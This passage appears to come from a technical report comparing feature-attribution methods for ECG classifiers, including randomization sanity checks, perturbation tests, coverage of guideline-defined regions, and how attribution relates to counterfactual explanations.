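In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test of whether a map depends on what the network has learned. They replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from output to input, and drew a new map after each step. If the map barely changes, it can't explain much about the trained network. On photographs, gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same. The guided maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained network.

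Arends and colleagues ran this test on one AF network. For all 12 methods, the correlation with the original map dropped within the first three steps, about as fast as the network's AUC. For most methods, it ended near zero. For saliency, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation, it fell more slowly, and some correlation remained even when every layer was random. The researchers conclude that these three methods do not depend fully on the learned weights, and warn that clinicians might rely on heatmaps with no connection to the prediction.

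The signs of the scores may also matter here. When Adebayo and colleagues compared the absolute values of IG scores, the maps still looked similar after several layers had been randomized. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost immediately. Saliency and SmoothGrad scores are usually unsigned. Two unsigned maps that are both larger around the QRS complex than on flat stretches will correlate, even if the networks have nothing in common. This explanation doesn't cover guided backpropagation, whose scores can be negative.

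*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues that even a faithful map should keep some of its pattern while only the upper layers are random, because the lower layers still respond to the same features and the strongest responses will probably still dominate the output. In a ResNet, the type of network used in Utrecht, extra connections also carry information around the random layers. These effects could explain why the correlation fell slowly for three methods, but not why some correlation remained when no learned layers were left. The remaining correlation must come from the ECG, the design of the network and the way the method calculates its scores.

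A map of pure noise would score perfectly on this test because it correlates with nothing. Binder and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only to check whether random weights change the map, not to rank the methods that pass. By that standard, all 12 methods passed in Utrecht.

The outcome can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes image tasks designed to control for this, and both plain gradients and guided backpropagation pass on them. Guided Grad-CAM failed on photographs but ended near zero on the ECG network. Results from one AF network may not hold for the other eight diagnoses.

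### Disturbing the highest-ranked samples

For the perturbation test, the researchers ranked the samples of each ECG by absolute score. They replaced the top 1% with values interpolated from neighbouring samples, added some random noise and ran the network again. They repeated this until they had altered 30% of the data. A method does well on this test if the AUC falls steeply.

With SmoothGrad's ranking, the AUC fell to about 0.50, no better than guessing. It fell to about 0.65 for saliency, gradient × input and DeepLiftSHAP, and to about 0.75 for most other methods. For Grad-CAM it was still 0.92.

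The added noise probably favours some methods. Let $g_i$ be the gradient at sample $i$, and suppose the program adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a set of samples $S$. If the noise is small, the standard deviation of the change in the output is about

$$\sigma \sqrt{\sum_{i \in S} g_i^2}$$

For a set of a given size, this is largest when $S$ contains the samples with the steepest gradients, the ones saliency ranks highest. SmoothGrad's averaging should help it cope with larger noise. The test therefore partly measures where noise does the most damage, which is almost what saliency and SmoothGrad estimate. The paper also says in one place that the noise is added and in another that it is multiplied. Multiplied noise would be larger where the signal is taller, which would favour gradient × input. None of this explains why DeepLiftSHAP did well.

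Suh, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram*, used a perturbation without noise and got a very different ranking from the one in Utrecht, where saliency had done well and Grad-CAM worst. Their network detects beats that come too early in eight-second, single-lead recordings. They replaced 16-sample stretches with their average values, starting once with the highest-ranked stretches and once with the lowest-ranked, and compared the damage. On the resulting score, where higher is better and a random ranking gets about 0, Grad-CAM and IG both reached 0.89 and saliency only 0.35.

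The tasks differ too. Suh and colleagues tested whether a map could pick out one abnormal beat among several, which even a coarse map can do, and Grad-CAM did this far better than the other methods. The Utrecht networks received a single beat in eight leads. Grad-CAM normally takes its map from a late layer, where the network has mixed the leads and shortened the signal, so the map can't show which lead mattered and shows the timing only roughly.

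### Why no method wins every test

SmoothGrad's maps were the most stable, and disturbing the samples it ranked highest hurt the classifiers' performance the most. However, its maps still somewhat resembled those from a randomised network. Guided Grad-CAM's maps were the least stable, but they had almost no correlation with those from a randomised network. Choosing a method by these scores therefore requires deciding which test to trust.

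Binder and colleagues found a similar conflict on photographs. They blurred the patches that each method ranked highest and measured the fall in the network's output. Guided backpropagation beat gradients, gradient × input and IG in this test but did worse than all three when the weights were random. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs, also beat those three in the blurring test.

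The tests can give conflicting results for the same method. Suppose a method marks the steepest parts of every ECG and ignores the network. Its stability across retraining would be a perfect 1, because every retrained copy of the network would get the same map. Its correlation after randomisation would also be 1, which is the worst possible result. It might still do well in the perturbation test, because the steepest parts are mostly in the QRS complex, which matters for several of the nine diagnoses.

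SmoothGrad's maps did change with the weights, but some of its 0.82 may have the same source as the correlation that remained after randomisation. Comparing the 0.82 with the correlation between maps from two untrained networks would show how much. The perturbation test could also include a ranking by steepness alone, to check how much SmoothGrad improves on it.

### A test with a known answer

Wagner and colleagues chose a task where they knew which part of the ECG the network should use. They trained networks on a public collection of 21,799 ECGs to measure the height of the P wave, the R peak or the T wave in each of 12 leads. An attribution map for the P wave in lead V1, for example, should highlight the P wave in V1. They tested saliency, IG, LRP and Grad-CAM on a small and a large convolutional network for each of the three measurements, which made six experiments.

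For each map, they calculated the share of the attribution that fell in the correct lead. IG and LRP had the highest shares in the six chest leads, and saliency had the highest in the six limb leads. The limb leads are a harder case because four of them can be calculated from the other two, so a network can get the same information from several leads. Saliency also varied less from one ECG to the next.

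The methods differed more clearly in timing. Saliency was the only method whose attribution peaked around the correct wave in all six experiments. The other three put most of their attribution on the R peak, even when the network was measuring the P wave or the T wave. A network may use the R peak as a timing reference, so some attribution there could be correct. IG scores also tend to follow the height of the signal, which is a problem too when researchers check maps against ECG guidelines.

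These results favour saliency over IG, as the Utrecht perturbation test did, but they don't rely on added noise. They also suggest that saliency's incomplete drop after randomisation is weak evidence against it. However, measuring a wave is simpler than diagnosing a disease, so a method that works for measurement may not work for diagnosis.

Diagnostic networks usually have no known correct explanation to check a map against. *Unlocking the black box* (A. Krishna, Lang and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract from Freiburg, describes a network that detects heart attacks in emergency patients with chest pain. The network was trained on 29,001 ECGs and had an AUC of 0.83. Grad-CAM, saliency and a variant of SmoothGrad all highlighted clinically relevant regions, but different ones on the same ECG. The abstract gives no agreement score. If a cardiologist finds all three maps reasonable,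 they can't use that judgement to decide which one to believe.

### Other networks and other inputs

The Utrecht networks share one design and were trained on ECGs from one hospital. The researchers chose a single design so that differences between architectures would not affect the comparison, but their rankings may not hold for other designs or hospitals. *Position* (2026) argues that stability is a property of a network and a method together, because which of two networks is more stable can depend on the method.

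*EEG-Xplain* (Ma and Wang, 2026) applied IG, GradientSHAP, SHAP, LIME, occlusion (masking parts of the signal) and Grad-CAM to several large models trained on recordings of brain activity (EEGs). One task was to distinguish people with depression from healthy controls. For the controls and the model CBraMod, Grad-CAM's average rank correlation with the other methods was −0.36, while each of the others averaged about 0.70. If these figures are averages over the other five methods, the average correlation among the five methods without Grad-CAM must have been about 0.97. The same calculation gives 0.71 for another model, EEGMamba, on the controls, and 0.92 for both models on people with depression. Agreement among the same methods therefore varied with the model and the diagnosis.

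These correlations are much higher than most of the Utrecht ones, but the comparison is much coarser. Ma and Wang averaged the maps of 100 samples and then ranked 19 electrodes, whereas the Utrecht study compared maps point by point on single ECGs.

The form of the input can also affect explanations. Hutchinson, Nkgari and Alahmadi (2026), in *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations*, trained two identical networks on pictures of single heartbeats, one with plain pictures and the other with the area under the QT interval coloured according to a clinical risk scale. Colour made the maps from all eight methods more stable when the input changed slightly, which is different from stability across retraining. The network trained on coloured pictures was also more accurate on new patients (AUC 0.90 compared with 0.72), so some of the gain in stability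 may come from the better model.

Of the three methods this report compares, the Utrecht study tested only IG. It left out attention weights because its networks are not transformers, and the researchers list the lack of counterfactual edits as a limitation.

### Six levels of explainability

Arends and colleagues also propose a scale for how much an explanation tells a doctor. The examples are theirs, slightly shortened.

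| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No explainability | "Atrial fibrillation: 97%" |
| 1 | Localisation | A heatmap over the P wave in lead V1 |
| 2 | Feature modulation | Shortening the PR interval makes the model more confident of sinus rhythm |
| 3 | Named features | ST elevation in lead V2 |
| 4 | Causal reasoning | ST elevation in some leads, with opposite changes in others, suggests a heart attack |
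| 5 | Expert-level explanation | A diagnosis that combines the ECG with the patient's history and the literature |

All 12 methods are at level 1, because they mark a place on the ECG without identifying the feature that mattered there. The researchers suggest that counterfactual edits from generative models, or models that explain a prediction by comparing the ECG with learned examples, might reach levels 2 and 3. For now, they advise treating attribution maps as exploratory tools and testing them on the task at hand.

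The scale ranks explanations by how informative they are and does not measure their faithfulness. Faithfulness is easier to check at Level 2, because a researcher can test a claim about the PR interval by shortening the interval and running the network again.

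## Attribution maps checked against ECG guidelines

An attribution map marks places on an ECG, and for many diseases clinical guidelines name the place a doctor should look. *Beyond Local Inspection* (Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues, 2026) used those places to score 13 gradient-based methods on four ECG classifiers. IG put nearly all of its score in the right place for one disease, but did worse than random numbers for two others. This is probably because IG's scores follow the height of the signal, which is low in the parts of the heartbeat that the guidelines name for those two diseases.

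### The regions that guidelines name

The researchers trained one convolutional network for each of four conditions on PTB-XL, a public ECG collection that Wagner and colleagues also used. Each network reads four seconds of a 12-lead ECG and gives a yes-or-no answer. The networks' AUCs ranged from 0.93 to 0.99.

In AV block, the impulse reaches the ventricles late or not at all, and the main sign is a PR interval above 200 milliseconds. In myocardial ischaemia, too little blood reaches the heart muscle, which can raise or lower the ST segment. Right and left bundle branch block widen the QRS complex and give it an unusual shape, such as an "M" in leads V1 and V2 for right bundle branch block.

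Two cardiologists set the start and end of each region on a standardised heartbeat. Each region has a reference mask, a list of time steps with the value 1 inside the region and 0 outside it. The guidelines also specify leads, but the masks record only timing and apply to all 12 leads, so a method gets full credit for highlighting the right moment in the wrong lead.

These conditions are a good test of whether a method just follows signal height. The QRS complex is usually the tallest part of the heartbeat, while most of the PR interval and the ST segment lie close to the isoelectric line, the resting level of the trace. A method that only followed signal height should do well on the bundle branch blocks and badly on the other two conditions.

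### From many heatmaps to one score

Gumpfer and colleagues pooled the heatmaps, because a single one can't show whether a pattern is typical of a method or peculiar to one patient. They kept only ECGs in which the network had correctly detected the condition, and cut two heartbeats from each. They stretched or shrank the heartbeats to 500 time steps so that each wave falls at about the same position in every beat. They then removed the negative scores, scaled the rest so that the largest was 1, and dropped anything below 0.05.

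Let $R_{b,l,t}$ be the remaining score for beat $b$, lead $l$ and time step $t$, and let $M_t$ be the mask. Coverage is the share of the total score that falls inside the mask:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{b,l,t} M_t R_{b,l,t}}{\sum_{b,l,t} R_{b,l,t}} \times 100\%$$

A wide mask collects more of the score by luck than a narrow one. To correct for this, the researchers measured the coverage of a map of random numbers, which was 34.0% for the PR interval, 38.1% for the ST segment and 31.9% for the QRS complex. Normalized coverage compares a method with this chance level:

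$$\text{normalized coverage} = \frac{\text{coverage} - \text{chance}}{100\% - \text{chance}}$$

It is 100% if the whole score falls inside the mask, 0% at chance level and negative below it.

The chance levels suggest that the masks are wider than the segments they represent. The share of a random map's score that falls inside a mask should equal the share of the beat that the mask covers. At 75 beats a minute, 31.9% of a beat lasts about 255 milliseconds, but a QRS complex already counts as wide at 120 milliseconds. The three masks add up to 104% of a beat, although the segments don't overlap and leave out the T wave. The masks probably extend into neighbouring waves, so some of the coverage for the ST segment may belong to the T wave or the QRS complex.

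The researchers moved the mask boundaries to test how much their exact position mattered. Shifts of up to 10 time steps hardly changed the ranking of the methods. When they widened the masks by 20 steps on each side, several methods that had scored below chance on one condition scored above chance on all four, because the masks for the flat segments now included the QRS complex.

### IG's results

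| Condition | Region in the mask | IG's coverage | Chance | Normalized coverage | Correlation with signal height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV block | PR interval | 28.1% | 34.0% | −9.0% | 0.62 |
| Ischaemia | ST segment | 29.0% | 38.1% | −14.6% | 0.72 |
| Right bundle branch block | QRS complex | 96.2% | 31.9% | 94.4% | 0.68 |
| Left bundle branch block | QRS complex | 80.6% | 31.9% | 71.5% | 0.73 |

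For ischaemia, the formula gives

$$\frac{29.0 - 38.1}{100 - 38.1} = \frac{-9.1}{61.9} \approx -15\%$$

A map with no attribution inside the mask would score about −62%, so IG assigned some attribution to the ST segment, though less than a map of random values would.

IG averages 36% over the four conditions but falls below chance on two of them. Because an average can hide such failures, Gumpfer and colleagues rank methods by their result on their worst condition. They reason that a hospital chooses one method and then uses it for every patient, whatever the disease. Nine of the 13 methods fell below chance on at least one condition. Ischaemia was the worst condition for every method except VarGrad, which scores each sample by how much its gradient varies when noise is added.

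The 96.2% for right bundle branch block is also less impressive than it looks. Methods like IG concentrated their attribution on the R peak, but a cardiologist makes this diagnosis from the shape of the whole QRS complex. The mask covers the whole complex, so a map with one spike at the R peak scores as high as one that traces the "M".

The table's last column shows the Spearman correlation between the size of IG's scores and the absolute height of the signal. IG's mean correlation of 0.69 was the highest of the 13 methods.

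### Why flat segments get low scores

With a baseline of zero, the formula for IG becomes

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = x_i \, \bar{g}_i$$

where $x_i$ is the height of the signal at sample $i$ and $\bar{g}_i$ is the average gradient along the path. Suppose the R peak is 1.2 mV high with an average gradient of 0.1 per mV, and a sample in the ST segment is 0.1 mV high with an average gradient of 0.6. The R peak scores 0.12 and the ST sample 0.06. The ST sample gets half the credit even though the model is six times as sensitive to it. If the ST segment lay exactly on the isoelectric line, its score would be zero for any gradient.

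These scores are correct for what IG measures. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the effect of a feature relative to a baseline from the effect of a tiny change in it. Its example is a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. Someone with 1,000 dollars in the first and 50 in the second will get 1,050 from the first and 500 from the second. The first investment contributes more, but another dollar would add 10 dollars if put in the second and only 1.05 if put in the first. A cardiologist who asks whether the classifier responds to changes in the ST segment is asking about the effect of a small change, whereas IG with a zero baseline measures how much the segment contributes relative to that baseline.

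Individual ECGs show the same pattern. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (Dobiczek, Mozolewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient with a block in one branch of the left bundle. IG's scores dipped in leads V5 and V6 where the trace crossed the isoelectric line, and they were weak over the low, long T wave. The researchers suspect that the gradients vanish at the crossing. But if their baseline was zero, IG would multiply the gradient by a signal close to zero there, which would produce the dip even if the gradient were large.

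However, signal height does not explain all the results. The table shows selected methods on ischaemia and a control that uses the ECG itself as the map.

| Method | Correlation with signal height | Coverage of the ST segment | Normalized coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ECG itself | 1.00 | 35.1% | −4.8% |
| LRP | 0.73 | 4.6% | −54.0% |
| IG | 0.72 | 29.0% | −14.6% |
| Gradient × input | 0.65 | 47.7% | 15.5% |
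| Plain gradient | −0.09 | 32.8% | −8.6% |
| Gradient × SIGN | −0.09 | 52.2% | 22.8% |
| LRP with SIGN | 0.24 | 63.8% | 41.5% |

Gradient × input follows the signal nearly as closely as IG but stays above chance, while the plain gradient doesn't follow the signal and falls below chance. Gumpfer and colleagues suggest that gradient × input does better because it subtracts no baseline, but *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) points out that it has an implicit baseline of zero. If IG's baseline was also zero, subtracting it would change nothing, so the difference would have to come from IG's averaging of gradients over scaled-down copies of the ECG.

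### Replacing the height with its sign

Gumpfer and other researchers proposed SIGN in 2023 as a change to existing methods. The name stands for "Sign-based Improvement of Gradient-based explaNations", according to the PyPI page for their software, *Extended variant of ZeNNit with SIGNed explanations*. SIGN replaces the signal height $x_i$ with 1 if the signal is above zero and −1 if it is below. In the example above, the R peak would then score 0.1 and the ST sample 0.6.

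Adding SIGN to LRP raised coverage of the ST segment from 4.6% to 63.8% and gave LRP the best worst-case result of all the methods. Normalized coverage fell where the signal is tall, from 95.6% to 80.9% for right bundle branch block and from 91.0% to 63.7% for left bundle branch block.

This comparison isolates the effect of signal height unusually well. In example code for the SIGN software on PyPI, ordinary LRP and its SIGN version differ only in the rule for the input layer. If the rule simply swaps the height for its sign, then at every sample where the signal isn't zero

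$$R_i^{\text{LRP}} = |x_i| \, R_i^{\text{SIGN}}$$

The two maps contain the same information from the network. The whole difference between 4.6% and 63.8% comes from multiplying by the height of the ECG, then scaling the result and applying the 0.05 cut-off.

SIGN improves on the plain gradient for a different reason. Multiplying a gradient by 1 or −1 leaves its size unchanged, which is why the two gradient methods have the same correlation with signal height. But the coverage score counts only positive values. If ischaemia has lowered the ST segment to −0.1 mV, and lowering it further would raise the predicted probability, the gradient is negative and the pooling step deletes it. SIGN makes the gradient positive, so it counts. With absolute scores, the two methods would have had practically identical coverage, so the rise from 32.8% to 52.2% depends on how the researchers treated negative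 scores.

A little noise near the isoelectric line can move the signal from just above zero to just below and reverse the SIGN score. SIGN scores also no longer add up to the change in the prediction. Gumpfer and colleagues disclose that they are evaluating a method they invented, and they have published the code so that others can repeat the comparison.

### A poor method or an unexpected model

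Coverage measures plausibility, so if a map puts little of its score on the ST segment, the method may have failed to show what the network used, or the network may have used something else. A network could detect ischaemia from an inverted T wave, another common sign. It could use the R peak as a reference point within the beat, as Wagner and colleagues' networks may have done when they measured the P wave. To recognise a long PR interval, a network also has to detect where the QRS complex starts. Scoring with the masks would count some of the attribution to these features as error.

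Gumpfer and colleagues correctly reply that all 13 methods explained the same network for each condition, so the network can't be the reason the ST segment gets 4.6% of the score in one map and 63.8% in another. A low ST-segment score from LRP or IG is therefore not good evidence that a classifier neglects that segment.

They also argue that the ranking is informative because methods that disagree about a fixed model can't all be tracking it equally well. But methods that measure different things can disagree and all be right, as they did on the toy classifier. Take the model $F = 0.1r + 0.6s$, where $r$ is the height of the R peak and $s$ the height of the ST segment, with $r = 1.2$ and $s = 0.1$ as before. IG scores the R peak 0.12 and the ST segment 0.06, so the ST segment has 33% of the total. Gradient × SIGN scores them 0.1 and 0.6, so the ST segment has 86%. Both describe this model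 correctly. SIGN agrees better with the guideline mask only because a doctor expects to see the ST segment.

High coverage could also come from the opposite bias. VarGrad's scores tended to be larger where the signal was low, and its normalized coverage was 65.8% for AV block but −11.2% for right bundle branch block. The SIGN methods are more convincing because they stayed above chance on both the flat and the tall regions, and their maps moved towards a different region for each condition, which makes it less likely that they just favour one part of the heartbeat. These results still don't show that the highlighted samples caused the predictions.

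A map can highlight the expected region of an ECG and still fail a test of faithfulness. In their study of coloured ECGs, Hutchinson and colleagues scored how well each map focused on the QT region. They measured faithfulness separately, by altering the highlighted parts and recording how far the predicted risk fell. On plain images, IG had a median of 0.69 for focus but only 0.01 for faithfulness, and occlusion had 0.75 and −0.63. However, the network missed 102 of the 125 at-risk heartbeats on these images, so the predicted risk was often already too low to fall much. On coloured images, where the network was more accurate, IG's faithfulness was 0.63.

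Asking cardiologists to mark each ECG doesn't remove the problem. Dobiczek and colleagues had two experts mark the important stretches of 20 ECGs without seeing the predictions. Of four attribution methods, IG matched the marks best, with a Dice score of 0.47. The Dice score is twice the overlap divided by the combined size of the two marked areas. Unlike normalized coverage, it isn't corrected for chance, so a map that highlighted an entire lead would also score 0.47 if the experts had marked 31% of it. The score was about the same whether the diagnoses agreed (0.47) or not (0.48), which is consistent with the maps partly following the shape of the ECG instead of the reasons for the prediction.

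*Evaluating gradient based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps* also compared nine methods, including integrated gradients, using medical experts' judgments and a perturbation test. No method was consistently best.

### Agreement that comes from the signal

IG, LRP and gradient × input all multiply by the signal. If all three highlight the R peak, they may agree for that reason alone, so a doctor could be wrong to count this as three pieces of evidence that the classifier uses the peak. Ancona and colleagues proved that a common version of LRP gives the same map as gradient × input in networks that use only ReLUs, which replace negative values with zero. They also found that DeepLIFT is usually a good approximation of IG. Gumpfer and colleagues' LRP used a large stabilising constant, which weakens small contributions and may be one reason its results differ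 so much from those of gradient × input.

A rough calculation shows how much agreement the signal can create. If two maps have nothing in common except their link with signal height, the correlation between them is about the product of their correlations with it. For IG and LRP on ischaemia, that is

$$0.72 \times 0.73 \approx 0.53$$

The sizes of IG and LRP scores could therefore have a correlation of 0.53 even if the two methods agree on nothing about the classifier. The high correlations between related methods in the Utrecht study may have a similar cause.

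Some counterfactual edits share this weakness. Ancona and colleagues show that setting one input to zero and measuring the change in the output is also equivalent to multiplying that input by an average gradient. A sample on the isoelectric line is already at zero, so the edit changes nothing and the sample gets no credit. IG and this edit can therefore both score the ST segment as unimportant even if raising it by 0.1 mV would reverse the diagnosis.

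Gumpfer and colleagues acknowledge that when every method highlights the same unexpected region, their framework can't distinguish a shortcut in the model from a bias the methods share. Changing the ST segment to another realistic height and rerunning the network would test this more directly. They chose not to run perturbation tests because an altered ECG may look unlike any real one.

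## Why important features and decisive edits can differ

Gumpfer and colleagues did not test whether changing the highlighted part of an ECG would change the diagnosis. Kommiya Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, ran this kind of test on tabular datasets, one of them from a hospital. They took the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest and searched for counterfactuals that changed only those features. These searches often failed, while searches among lower-ranked features succeeded. A feature can contribute to a prediction without being able to reverse it, so the failures do not necessarily mean the rankings were wrong. Feature rankings and counterfactuals may also compare the patient with different reference points.

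### Necessity and sufficiency

The study builds on a theory of actual causality, which deals with the causes of a single event. A feature value is a but-for cause of a prediction if changing that value alone would change the prediction. It is an actual cause if changing it would do so for at least some values of the other features. Put in medical terms, one of the paper's examples is a classifier that diagnoses a disease when

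$$0.4x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.1x_3 \geq 0.5$$

A patient with all three findings has a total of 0.6. Removing $x_1$ lowers the total to 0.2 and changes the diagnosis, so $x_1$ is a but-for cause. Removing either $x_2$ or $x_3$ alone lowers the total to 0.5, which still reaches the threshold. These two findings are actual causes without being but-for causes, because each would decide the diagnosis only if the other were missing.

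To turn these ideas into measures, a program searches for $n$ different counterfactuals for each of $N$ cases. Let $V_{\text{all}}$ be the number it finds when it may change every feature, $V_{\text{only } j}$ the number when it may change only feature $j$, and $V_{\text{not } j}$ the number when it may change every feature except $j$. Then

$$\text{necessity}(j) = \frac{V_{\text{only } j}}{nN} \qquad \text{sufficiency}(j) = \frac{V_{\text{all}} - V_{\text{not } j}}{nN}$$

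Necessity is 1 if changing this feature alone reverses the prediction every time. Sufficiency is 1 if the search always finds a counterfactual when every feature can change and never finds one when this feature is held fixed. Both scores depend on the quality of the search, since a counterfactual the program misses counts the same as one that doesn't exist.

The maximum necessity score also depends on the type of feature. A yes-or-no feature has only one other value, so changing it alone can produce only one distinct counterfactual. If the program looks for eight counterfactuals, that feature's necessity can't exceed 12.5%, however decisive it is.

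### How often the top features could reverse a prediction

Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues trained neural networks on four data sets and explained 200 test cases from each. They searched for one to eight counterfactuals per case with DiCE, a method that favors counterfactuals that differ from one another. On the three financial data sets, they also used the original 2017 search, restarted from random points. They did not test IG or attention weights.

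| Data set | Features | Prediction | Necessity of the top three features, changed one at a time | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult-Income | 8 | Income above $50,000 | Mostly low | Near 0 |
| LendingClub | 8 | Loan repaid | Almost 100% for LIME's top feature when the search needs one counterfactual, less when it needs more | Below 20% with DiCE |
| German-Credit | 20 | Good or bad credit risk | Never above 50%, often below 30% | Near 0 |
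| HospitalTriage | 222 | Admission to hospital | Almost twice as high for LIME's third feature as for its first or second | Near 0 |

In the financial data, a higher-ranked feature was still usually more necessary than a lower-ranked one, with one exception in LIME's ranking for Adult-Income. LendingClub's most important feature was the grade that the company gives each loan, which LIME put first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. Changing the grade alone was nearly always enough to reverse the prediction once. But the grade has only seven levels, so changing it alone can produce at most six counterfactuals, which explains some of the fall in necessity with eight counterfactuals.

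The researchers also compared each top feature with all the features outside the top three. In German-Credit, changing those other features succeeded almost every time, but there are 17 of them, and changing 17 features can do more than changing one. Changing a single low-ranked feature, or three random ones, would have been a fairer comparison. The near-zero sufficiency scores have the same weakness, since holding one feature fixed leaves the search 19 others to change in German-Credit and 221 in the hospital data.

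Another test ranked features by how often the counterfactuals changed them. In the German-Credit dataset, the correlation between DiCE's ranking scores and those of LIME or SHAP was below 0.25 and sometimes negative. DiCE's top two features in 98% of cases were the number of existing credits and the number of dependants, which LIME ranked 13th and 18th.

However, counting how often a feature is changed ignores the size of the changes. Suppose a model returns 1 when $0.45x_1 + 0.1x_2 \geq 0.5$, and both values are 1. To reverse the prediction, $x_1$ has to fall by just over 0.11 or $x_2$ by just over 0.5. Although $x_2$ has to move 4.5 times as far, DiCE changed the two features about equally often, which gave them scores of 0.975 and 0.967. LIME scored them 0.34 and 0.07, a ratio close to 4.5.

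### The hospital data

The hospital model predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted. Its inputs are 13 triage variables, 9 demographic details and 200 yes-or-no entries for the patient's complaints. The model had an AUC of 0.87.

LIME's third-ranked feature produced more counterfactuals than the first two. Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues attribute this to the Emergency Severity Index, the urgency level that a triage nurse assigns, which ranked third in about 26% of the test cases. The index also has more levels than a yes-or-no complaint, so changing it alone can produce more counterfactuals when the search needs more than one.

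DiCE rated the triage variables as most important, LIME the complaints, and SHAP the demographic details. The correlation between LIME and SHAP was almost zero. An auditor who used only LIME might therefore conclude that the model makes little use of details such as race or religion.

The choice of reference probably explains some of this. The researchers ran SHAP with each feature's median as the reference. If fewer than half of the patients have a complaint, its median is "no", so a patient without the complaint matches the reference and gets a score of zero for it. SHAP did give many complaints scores close to zero, whereas LIME spread its scores more widely.

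Attribution and counterfactuals agreed better in a model that separates mild cognitive impairment from Alzheimer's disease. In *A comprehensive interpretable machine learning framework for mild cognitive impairment*, Vlontzou, Athanasiou and colleagues (2025) trained a support vector machine, rather than a neural network, on 54 genetic variants and the volumes of 145 brain regions. The features that their counterfactuals changed most often were largely those that SHAP ranked highest, such as the size of the lateral ventricles. The researchers generated one counterfactual per patient without seeking variety. This may have improved agreement, since Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues also found better agreement without DiCE's reward for variety.

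### When findings back each other up

Redundancy is the simplest reason for an important feature to have low necessity. In the toy classifier $a + b - ab$, when a patient has both a missing P wave and an irregular rhythm, each finding has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1, although IG assigns each half the credit.

The top features in German-Credit scored low on both necessity and sufficiency, so this kind of redundancy can't be the whole explanation there. Low scores on both are typical of a model that adds up many weak signs. Suppose a diagnosis requires 12 of 20 equally weighted signs and a patient has 15. All 15 contribute equally to the diagnosis, but none is necessary, because removing any one leaves 14. None is sufficient either, because one sign alone is fewer than the 12 required.

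A liver-disease model gives a clinical example of different changes leading to the same prediction. Alalawi (2026), in *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, used DiCE to find four counterfactuals that changed one patient's prediction from cirrhosis to healthy. SHAP ranked cholinesterase, an enzyme that falls as liver cells are lost, as this model's most important marker of cirrhosis, but all four counterfactuals left it essentially unchanged. Two of them altered only ALT, cholesterol, creatinine and total protein. The data included only 30 patients with cirrhosis, and a separate run, apparently for the same patient, instead gave large rises in albumin and bilirubin. A rise in bilirubin usually means worsening liver function, so a change that reverses this model's prediction need not resemble recovery.

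*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) extends the question to IG and to a deep network that detects bleeding on brain scans. A region is sufficient if the network gives about the same output when given only that region, and necessary if hiding it lowers the output to its value for an average image. In 20 scans, many methods found sufficient regions, at least at some settings, but no standard method, including IG, found necessary ones.

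In patients with several bleeds, a sufficient region covered one or two of them, while a necessary region included at least part of every bleed. In one scan, hiding all the bleeds lowered the network's output only to about 0.64, its output for an average image. With a threshold of 0.5, the network would still have reported bleeding, so removing a necessary region in this sense does not always reverse the diagnosis.

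### A counterfactual as the baseline

Attribution and counterfactual edits can also differ because they start from different references. IG compares the patient with a baseline, often all zeros, and what zero means depends on how the researchers scaled the data. In an image scaled from 0 to 1, zero is black. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) scaled each EEG channel so that zero is its average in the training data, so a baseline of zeros would be a constant signal at each channel's average.

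A counterfactual $x^*$ of the same patient can replace these baselines. By completeness, the IG scores then add up to $F(x) - F(x^*)$, the change in probability the edit produced. Both explanations are then about why the classifier gave this patient the diagnosis instead of a normal result.

The choice of baseline affects whether IG can detect a missing P wave in AF. Suppose the trace is flat at 0 mV where the P wave should be, and the average gradient there is −1 per mV because a higher signal would lower the predicted probability of AF. With a flat line as the baseline, the score is $(0 - 0) \times (-1) = 0$, so IG assigns the missing P wave no importance. If the baseline is instead a counterfactual trace with a P wave of 0.15 mV at that point, the score is $(0 - 0.15) \times (-1) = 0.15$.

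*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in medical images. Manometry measures pressure in the gullet during swallowing, and some disorders appear as missing pressure. In a collapsed lung, air can appear as a dark area on an X-ray. A baseline of zeros resembles the disease in both cases, so IG gives low scores to the areas that matter most. The researchers call for a baseline that the classifier does not classify as diseased, that looks like a real image and that stays close to the patient's own.

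They also give a mathematical argument. Let $x^\circ$ be a perfect counterfactual, which differs from the patient's image only in the features that cause the diagnosis. Everywhere else $x_i - x^\circ_i = 0$, so the whole IG score falls on those features. For any other baseline $b$, and provided that the gradients are bounded and change smoothly,

$$\lVert \mathrm{IG}(x; b) - \mathrm{IG}(x; x^\circ) \rVert \leq C\, \lVert b - x^\circ \rVert$$

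where $C$ depends on the classifier's gradients and on the distance from $x$ to $x^\circ$. A baseline closer to the perfect counterfactual has a smaller maximum error, though its actual error may not be smaller.

### Overlap with the regions that experts marked

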